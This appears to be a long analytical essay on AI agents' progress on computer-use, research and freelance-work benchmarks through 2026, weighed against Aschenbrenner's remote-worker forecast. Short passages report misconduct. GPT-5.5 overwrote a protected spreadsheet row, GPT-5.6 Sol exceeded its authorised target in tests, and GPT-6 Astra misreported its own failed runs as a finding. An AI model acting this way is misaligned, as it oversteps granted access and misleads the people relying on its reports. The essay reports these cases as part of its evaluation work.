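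In June 2026 the group behind OSWorld released *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a much harder test with 108 tasks. These take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original tasks, and most involve two or more programs or websites.

In one task, the agent has to submit a claim for travel expenses. It reads a guide to the company's old claims website, finds the correct amounts among receipts and bank records, and looks up the employee's details in a previous claim. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what it should do. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user. Another model plays the user.

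The full-completion score counts a task only if the agent gets everything right. The partial score gives credit for checkpoints within each task, which average about 27. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the new tasks and earned a partial score of 54.8%. Each attempt cost about $72.

Success rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed any that take people more than 163 minutes. METR had estimated a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for the slightly older Opus 4.6 on software tasks. The scoring rules differ, but the gap is large enough to show that a long time horizon on software tasks does not automatically carry over to other computer work.

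Changes to the interface had only a modest effect. Allowing several actions per turn raised Opus 4.8's completion rate from 18.5% to 20.6%, or about two more tasks, and Opus 4.7's from 13.9% to 18.2%, or about five more. GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

### Lost instructions and skipped checks

Yuan and colleagues read records of the runs to find out why agents failed. They concluded that agents could usually operate the programs and write code, but forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. The two categories of activity that covered recovering from errors and repairing them took up less than 7% of any model's effort.

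In a purchasing task, for example, a message in the team's chat overrode an earlier rule, and a later message changed the budget and the choice of suppliers. Agents acted on the first instructions but often failed to revise their decisions when new information arrived. On the expense claim, an agent read the rules, compared the bank charges and submitted the form, but some details were wrong or missing.

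This diagnosis fits the results from longer context windows, where models recalled facts well but had trouble keeping track of changes. But it is an interpretation of failed runs. The researchers did not test whether agents would succeed if a scaffold reminded them of every requirement and made them check their work, so the agents may have failed more because they didn't habitually do these things than because they couldn't.

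Agents also still had trouble controlling the screen in some tasks. In one, an advertisement kept moving across a travel website. The agent correctly identified the button that would close it, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. Among the tasks that people can do in less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and 11% were easy. Some of these tasks required quick reactions or a careful look at an edited image, which are difficult for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots.

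Leading models also avoided the screen when they could. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, direct connections to programs and file operations, while Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the visible interface. Working directly with files can save time but can also bypass a program's protections. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

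Models can complete some tasks that require many actions. GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a Pokémon game, as OpenAI noted when it questioned the ARC-AGI-3 test, but it completed only 27% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. A Pokémon game takes many hours, but it stores the player's progress, and its goals do not change partway through, as a computer task's can when an email arrives. A scaffold can also play part of the game by supplying a map or finding routes, so finishing is better evidence of a model's ability when the model works from the screen alone. The Pokémon runs with Continual Harness avoided part of this problem because they began without hand-made tools.

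### Results since the launch

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a month after OSWorld 2.0 appeared, and completion rates rose sharply. The table shows results from Snorkel AI, a partner in the project, for agents allowed up to 500 steps.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
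| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% or 31.4% | 77.7% or 68.3% |

Opus 5 has two entries at maximum effort, and Snorkel AI doesn't explain why their scores differ. The entries may come from different releases of the benchmark. Even the lower score is one and a half times Opus 4.8's. If a completed task earns full credit, the higher score implies that Opus 5 earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. An employer could use some of that work, but someone would have to find out which parts were wrong.

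Thinking effort mattered more on the long tasks than on the short ones. At low effort, Opus 5 completed 19% or 22% of the long tasks, depending on the entry. This makes sense if the long tasks depend on planning and tracking requirements, which longer reasoning can help with.

Scores for later models are harder to compare. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% for full completion and 77.9% for partial credit, but notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading. These changes may have raised the scores. Tabbit's summary of the Fable 5.1 release gives partial scores of 75.4% for Opus 5 and 72.9% for Fable 5. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists the same two models at 70.6% and 66.1%.

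Agents have also become faster. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of response times, GPT-6 Astra earned a partial score of 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% in about 75 minutes. OpenAI also updated its scaffold at the same time to make computer use faster, so users' time savings come from both the model and the scaffold.

The most comparable results for the newest models come from a different test, Agents' Last Exam. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on its current version. These scores measure professional work more than screen use, because only 34% of the exam's public tasks had graphical software as their main tool, according to Yuan and colleagues.

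### Access, practice and general ability

On the short tasks, access to a computer contributed least to the gain. It was necessary, but general models that had it in mid-2025 scored from 4% to 41%. Training in how to read a screen and click accurately helped much more, whether developers trained the main model or added a smaller one to do the pointing. Sharper images and higher step limits then let models use those skills more fully.

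The later rise to 86% is harder to attribute, because developers improved their models' general reasoning while continuing to train them for computer use, and they have not published results that separate the two effects. The long tasks suggest that general ability matters more once a model can operate the programs, because remembering requirements and checking work are useful in any job. But developers can also train models to do these things, so progress on OSWorld 2.0 does not prove that better access released a latent ability.

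Aschenbrenner was right that one interface could open up many programs at once and that agents would improve quickly, but he was wrong to treat computer use as mainly a matter of access. After his essay, developers needed about 18 months to get agents past the original human average on simple tasks. Even the best agents still complete no more than half of jobs that take an hour or more.

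## Uneven progress across tasks and the role of targeted practice

Agents learned to operate a computer largely because developers trained them to. If most other gains since 2024 came about the same way, the models' apparent general ability may be a large collection of skills that developers taught separately. If removing constraints released a general ability, performance should have risen broadly, including on work that nobody trained the models to do. If the gains came from practice instead, they should be concentrated where practice is easy to provide, mostly on tasks that a program can set in large numbers and mark automatically.

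The spread of gains across tasks does not clearly show whether they came from targeted practice. Developers can use automatic marking to reward correct answers in training, and the model can use it to test its own attempts while it works. Gains concentrated on checkable tasks could therefore come from better feedback during the task as well as from practice. And if developers train a model on enough kinds of task, its gains will look broad even if they came from targeted practice.

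### The sceptics' case

Patel, who had doubted Aschenbrenner's forecast in 2024, argued in a 2025 essay that building skills into models beforehand would be pointless if they were about to learn on the job as people do. People don't need to practice using every program they might one day need. Yet AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers to build training environments in which models practice specific skills, such as navigating a website or building a financial model in Excel.

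He gave the example of a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could easily train a model to do that, but her job is full of such small tasks, many of them specific to her lab, and nobody will build a training program for each one.

Patel's inference from the companies' spending is weaker than his example, because a company that expected to have a general learner in three years would still want to sell a good spreadsheet agent this year.

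Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a related problem when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He suspected that models did so well on tests, yet had so little economic effect, because researchers took ideas for training from the tests. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Most people would expect a better career for a student who does well after only 100. *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

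Some of the evidence for this is old. The Yale Review describes experiments in which models did much worse on simple arithmetic problems, such as adding up the kiwis someone had picked, when the question mentioned that a few of them were small. But similar complaints continue. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

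### Whether developers can aim at METR's tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, argues that the growth in METR's time horizons may mostly reflect practice rather than steady general progress. During 2025 the leading models' horizons lay between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. Solving one more of them raises a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. These tasks are mainly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, and the topics of most METR tasks are published. A company that wanted a longer horizon could therefore order training data on both subjects.

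The post argues that METR measures models on the work they have practised most, because companies want those skills anyway. It does not claim that companies train models on them to improve their results on METR's graph. One possible sign of the effect of practice is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but none of the six that take two to four. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training on them for safety reasons. This is a guess, and the model may also have failed because the tasks were longer.

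METR staff replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the curve they fit, and some readers who reanalysed the data agreed. But a researcher on the original paper accepted that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people read too much into the results.

If practice matters so much, it should show up in which tasks models find easy. Ryan Greenblatt, who led the experiments on password-locked models, has described agents as strongest on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. In 2026 an analyst tested this description and other explanations on METR's own tasks. GPT-5.4 explored each task and graded it on about 25 yes-or-no properties, such as whether an agent could cheaply check its score and whether the task resembled common training material. For each task and model, the analyst then calculated

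residual = observed success rate − p(t),

where p(t) is the success rate that METR's curve predicts for a task that takes people time t. A positive residual means that the task is easier for the model than its length would suggest. The analyst averaged the residuals over four models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The properties explained very little. The analyst had picked three in advance as the most promising, including one based on Greenblatt's description. All three had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. The only property that stood out from the longer list was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and that was barely significant, on just one of three measures.

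METR's results are still open to this objection, because nearly all its tasks are automatically marked technical problems and so hardly vary in the respect that matters most. A study of professional basketball players might likewise find that height makes little difference to scoring, because nearly all of them are tall. The analyst still believes that progress is uneven, and suspects that it depends on how close a task is to the training data and whether an agent can improve its solution in small steps. But anyone who offers a simple rule for which jobs AI will do next should be less confident after this result.

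### A wave of theorems

The best evidence for breadth comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. These figures do not support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, a narrower skill that can consist of trying many candidates until one breaks the conjecture.

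OpenAI's release of 372 results in October shows a similar mix. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they span most broad areas of mathematics and that 78 of them, or 21%, are counterexamples. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it got results on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI said that almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Each used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average. Nobody could have built a scaffold for each of so many problems, and such results evidently don't require a run with 10,000 agents like the one in September.

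The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), "could not be farther apart". The trick, taken from ergodic theory, is to replace a geometric space with a different kind of object. This is a good example of transfer, because a model that had only memorised which method goes with which type of question would be unlikely to use the same trick on both problems.

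Practice still explains much of this progress. Mathematics is about the easiest subject to practise, because a computer can check a formal proof and the literature supplies an enormous number of problems. If developers had trained a model heavily on proofs of every kind, we would expect it to do well across mathematics. These results do count against the narrowest form of the practice explanation, in which a model can solve only the types of problem it has practised. The earlier experiments in which small models made almost no progress with unfamiliar kinds of solution look like a poor guide to models of this size.

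### Two tests of research judgement

A model's judgment about which research is worth doing is much harder to grade than a proof, so it is a better test of whether ability has spread. Two benchmarks from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight problems in AI research, on subjects such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. The model under test wrote no code. It described an experiment, a fixed coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model decided what to try next, with a budget of 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts worked through the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard. The main measure is

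compute multiplier = expert's processor time / model's processor time,

with both times taken at the point where each reached the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which means they are reaching good answers sooner. Their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no recent acceleration.

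Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training directly for this skill. If so, the improvement is a by-product of other progress, as the general-ability explanation predicts. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human experts' submissions did either.

The tasks were designed to be quick to mark, however, and on four of them Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models with the scoring method hidden. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the much weaker Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, this could be chance, and the experts always had a score to work with. But if the drop is real, practice can't explain it, because each model had the same training in both conditions. Much of what models gain from checkable tasks would then come from having a score to guide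 their work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred, without feedback to guide them. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers were confident and the scores were well apart. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%. Almost all the models fell within that range, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

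Two models that were among the best on general tests of agents did about as well as guessing on this test, as the practice explanation would predict. But the test is small, and its answers are opinions. A reader of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form considered opinions.

Fable 5 also did worse when both proposals in a pair addressed the same research question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, but on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. A model that consistently applies the wrong standard may be easier to correct than one that cannot judge at all.

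The two benchmarks also test different parts of research. TasteVal gives the model a problem and lets it learn from its experiments, while TASTE has the model judge which project is worth starting. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found something closer to the reverse when they compared more than 90,000 model proposals with what researchers in four fields went on to publish. The models matched the researchers on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The results may differ because *IdeaTaste* measured resemblance to later papers rather than quality.

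*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) also asked agents to choose the next experiment, using the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. Opus 5.5, which had beaten the experts on TasteVal, met only 40.5% of the marking criteria, and GPT-6 Astra met 40.8%. The criteria follow what a laboratory actually decided, so the agents may have lost some marks for reasonable alternatives. Even so, skill at planning AI experiments does not seem to have carried over fully to biology, where experiments are slow and developers have had less reason to give models practice.

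Reilly and colleagues report that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and that one-sentence hints showed they had the knowledge to choose better. This may reflect a latent ability, but if the hint identifies which evidence matters, the agent no longer has to make the judgement that the test is meant to measure.

Developers may be able to improve even a model's judgement through targeted practice. Tong et al. (2026) used 700,000 pairs of papers to train a model to judge research ideas. Each pair had one highly cited paper and one less cited paper from the same field and period. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but they are free to collect.

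### People need practice too

A defender of general ability can point out that people also need practice. Surgeons train for years, accountants study balance sheets before anyone hires them, and schools are purpose-built training environments. So needing practice doesn't prove that a model lacks general ability.

The sceptics' better point is that models may need more practice than people to learn the same task. Patel's biologist can learn to recognise cells on her own laboratory's slides after a few corrections, whereas a model may need a specially built set of examples. In Chollet's terms, the two may end up with the same skill, but the biologist acquired it more efficiently. Defenders of the unhobbling argument may answer that evolution and childhood gave her a long head start, and that pretraining should count as the model's equivalent. Nobody has a good way to measure her head start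 and the model's pretraining on the same scale.

A more practical reply is that a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as it likes. Suppose a training environment for one skill costs $100,000. If copies of the model use the skill a million times, practice costs ten cents per use, and it hardly matters how inefficiently the model learned. If one laboratory needs the skill 100 times, practice costs $1,000 per use. Wide practice could therefore automate much of the work common to many employers, such as tax returns and routine programming. It helps much less with whatever is specific to one workplace, which Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker was supposed to learn in its first few weeks.

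### Telling general ability from wide practice

The cleanest experiment would be to leave something out. A developer could remove a whole occupation, say insurance claims, from every stage after pretraining, train the model as usual on everything else, and calculate

transfer = gain in the omitted field / average gain in the practised fields,

using the log(p / (1 − p)) scale for both. A value near one would mean that practice elsewhere had been almost as good as practice on the job, and a value near zero would mean that the field needed its own training. Only the developers can run this experiment on leading models, because outsiders do not know what the training contained. That is also why Jaffe and Sherburn can only say that companies "may" not be training for research taste.

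Outsiders can instead invent a new kind of task and test it on a series of models released before it existed. If each model does better than the last, the improvement cannot have come from practice aimed at that task. If scores stay flat across the older models and jump only once the task is well known, practice becomes the more likely explanation. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to zero at its launch and rose steeply within months, even with the Standard harness. Practice would produce that pattern, but the models improved in many other ways over those months, and a test where scores start so close to zero can hide earlier progress.

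Researchers could also measure learning directly. They could give a model and a capable beginner the same unfamiliar job, documents and supervisor, then count the corrections each needs before its work is acceptable. A model with a general ability to learn should need fewer corrections in its second unfamiliar job than a model that has only practised widely, even if the two start with the same score.

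## Performance on real work and the remote-worker forecast

Employers care less about where a model's ability came from than whether its work is good enough to use. Situational Awareness predicted a "drop-in remote worker" by the end of 2027. This worker would finish whole projects to a professional standard, learn about a company from its documents and messages, work alone for weeks, and use ordinary software. With a year to go, there is evidence on each of these abilities, most of it about finishing whole projects.

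### Finishing projects to an employee's standard

In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to hand some of his own work to AI agents, but they failed at all of it (*How close is AI to taking my job?*). His colleagues Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) then turned the idea into a larger test in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They gave six leading models five kinds of task that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They marked the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee, so that a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%.

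A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Fable and Astra are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not reflect the 17-point gap between them on real work.

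A careful employee would have caught many of the models' mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

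A score of 65% does not mean that 65% of the job is done because, as Hong and colleagues point out, the models may have met the easier criteria. The researchers say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions from a person. But the test also understates how much AI can do at Epoch, because the researchers remove tasks that models have mastered. They dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

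### From 6 freelance projects to 38

The Remote Labor Index covers many more kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in October 2025 with 240 real projects from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the paid professionals' work on these projects at more than 6,000 hours and $140,000. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's work for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

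The best agent at launch completed 6 projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to 新智元's Chinese report *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

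The test setup also changed between the two dates. The Center for AI Safety ran the new models in Claude Code or Codex, added a tool for operating a desktop, and allowed up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a separate agent that opens the finished files, compares them with the brief and sends them back for revision. The Center says the critic improved results but doesn't say by how much, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the scaffold. The model mattered too, since Fable 5's rate was almost twice Opus 4.8's with the same type of scaffold. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50, but mainly because its tokens cost more.

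An agent could fail much of the index and still do an ordinary office job, because many remote employees never have to model a ring in 3D or animate an advertisement. But the index is easier than office work in one way, because each project comes with a clear brief and the necessary files, which a new employee often has to find.

### Reading the company's files

Leading models now have context windows long enough for the onboarding that Aschenbrenner proposed. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis published in June 2026, tests whether they can use a company's files well. Its 91 tasks require a model to sort through thousands of messy files, weigh people's competing demands, and produce a complex piece of work.

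Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. By this strict measure, one missed detail fails a task, and a person might miss a few as well. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources. These results suggest that, when onboarding a model, giving it the company's files is easier than getting it to use them well, though they date from the middle of the year and newer models may do better.

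### Working alone for weeks

The freelance projects took people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, which makes many of them longer than METR's software tasks. Surprisingly, the agents' success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. The agents could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

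This conflicts with the assumption behind time horizons, and with the results from OSWorld 2.0, where completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. One likely reason is that the freelance projects vary so much in kind that length barely predicts their difficulty. There were also few successes, only 15 for GPT-5.5, so a moderate decline across the groups could have gone unnoticed.

But no agent in these tests worked for weeks. The best case that agents can work so independently comes from software. The newsletter Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers" after its writers used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks in September. They were enthusiastic early users, and a large employer's figures are less striking. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes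 still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

The other 12% or so is still a notable amount of independent work at a company of that size. The figure shows that people normally stay involved, even in the field where AI is strongest. It doesn't measure how much human labour remains, because it counts a change that needed one sentence of guidance the same as one that a person half wrote.

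### Using ordinary software

Agents can now operate most office programs, though the best fully complete no more than half of the long tasks in OSWorld 2.0. For the freelance projects, which required more specialised skills, each agent had a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications for design, video, audio and documents. The newer models produced smoother animations and more accurate floor plans. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were still too crude for professional work.

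Poor control of software also limits how well AI models can check work. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no textures. Only someone who opened the 3D model in the right program would have noticed. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to do such checks and tuned it on earlier AI models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. An employer who relied on a similar agent to review work would approve many bad projects.

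### How far the benchmarks flatter the models

The benchmarks themselves may account for part of the gap between benchmark scores and performance on the job. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark, much as schools teach to a test. Some evidence comes from Mercor, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers. It wrote its own unpublished version of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and compared the scores.

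| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's version | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Harder tasks could explain why every score fell, but they don't explain as well why Fable 5 came last of these five models on the public tasks and first on the hidden ones. That pattern would appear if some models had been prepared for the public benchmark more than others, though Mercor also has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable.

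Even a score of 65% on hidden tasks is far above Fable 5's 15.8% on the freelance projects, so practice on public tests cannot fully explain the gap.

### Missing information or poor judgement

Models failed at most of the work even when they had information and access. The freelance agents had the brief, the files, the software and plenty of time, and the models in AA-Briefcase had thousands of documents. These results count against the explanation that models fail at jobs mainly because they lack information and access. That explanation suits Aschenbrenner best, because employers could remove the constraint without improving the model. Missing context may matter more inside a real company, where colleagues know many things that nobody has written down, but these tests don't include that unwritten knowledge.

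How much access a model gets also depends on whether companies trust it. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra described a test of whether models exceed their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A company would have good reason not to give its passwords to an agent that behaved like Sol. The result suggests that developers can reduce this obstacle by changing the model's behaviour, rather than by giving it more access.

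Poor judgement explains more of the observed mistakes. GPT-6 Astra had set the token budget itself, so it already had the information it needed when it misread its failed runs as a discovery. The Center for AI Safety found a similar weakness in the freelance agents, which were too optimistic about their own work and reluctant to examine it critically, so it added the critic. Models also did poorly on tests of research judgement, where they were often little better than chance at choosing between proposals.

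The critic's success complicates this, because its feedback adds no information beyond what is in the brief and the files. If the critic runs on the same model as the worker, the model must have some judgement that it fails to apply to its own output, and a scaffold can get it to use that judgement. That would be a case of unhobbling, though a limited one, since most projects still fell short after the critic had finished. The automated judge's errors could have come from poor judgement or poor software skill, since the judge could not assess a 3D model that it had failed to inspect.

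### Learning that lasts

Models that cannot learn on the job should fall behind people over months of the same work, but none of these tests lasts that long. Freelancers often start without knowing the client either, so forgetting what earlier clients wanted cannot be the main reason for the agents' failures on the freelance projects. Freelancers have spent years learning their trade, but a model's training is supposed to provide the equivalent.

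Epoch's graphics task comes closer to a real test. Epoch's designer learned the organisation's style by working there, while Fable 5.1 had to learn it from examples in one sitting and did so badly. This result fits the view that models need a better way to learn from experience, but the model's poor taste would explain it just as well.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and a third benchmark, and warns that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over a profession. Much of an employee's value comes from connecting one task to another, for example by remembering why a client rejected last year's plan. Models' failure to retain what they learn may therefore become a more visible problem as they get better at separate projects.

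### Slow adoption and the cost of failure

In 2026 OpenAI used "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what models can do and how people use them. This definition places the constraint in workplaces and habits, whereas Aschenbrenner had used "overhang" for ability that the models themselves could not yet apply. Slow adoption can explain why the economy changes less than benchmark scores do, but it can't explain the results from Epoch or the Remote Labor Index, where researchers gave the work directly to the models.

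Price is another reason for employers to hold back. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that many tasks already cannot justify paying for Fable 5.2. Failed attempts raise the price further. Suppose a client gives every project to an agent and can use only the successes. The expected cost of one usable result is then

cost per attempt / success rate.

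At its full budget of $150 per attempt and a success rate of 15.8%, Fable 5 would cost about $950 per acceptable project (150 / 0.158). The average project on the index was worth about $600. Many attempts probably cost less than the full budget, but the client also has to check every result, including the five out of six that are not good enough. Clients who stay with human freelancers may do so because it costs them less.

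This could change quickly. By the same formula, a usable result would cost at most $300 at a success rate of 50%. Epoch's chart-making task is a small example, as its staff began to automate the step once the model usually got it right.

### The jump in economic value

Aschenbrenner expected the drop-in worker to bring a jump in value, which he called a "sonic boom". No such worker has arrived, so this part of the forecast is untested, but less capable models have spread faster than he suggested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025. By early 2026, American users were getting an estimated $172 billion a year in value beyond what they paid.

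Evidence about jobs is harder to interpret. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The count leaves out cuts that employers made because of AI without saying so, and it may include cuts that they blamed on AI but would have made anyway.

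*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found gradual change in how models perform on work tasks. The study collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government classification of jobs. Most progress was broad and continuous, with little sign of sudden leaps confined to narrow groups of tasks. The study chose tasks that language models can attempt, so the finding may not hold for work that depends on specialised software or on months of shared history.

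Steady progress in ability can produce a jump in value, because work that is almost good enough may save an employer very little. But tasks differ in difficulty, so if ability rises smoothly, AI will meet employers' standards for different tasks at different times, as it did at Epoch for chart-making before graphic design. A jump across the whole economy would require AI to meet the standard in many jobs at about the same time. Aschenbrenner expected this because he thought the cost of fitting AI into a company would disappear for all remote jobs together. For that to happen, an agent would have to learn an unfamiliar job from the people around it, and nobody has yet shown one doing so over weeks of ordinary work.
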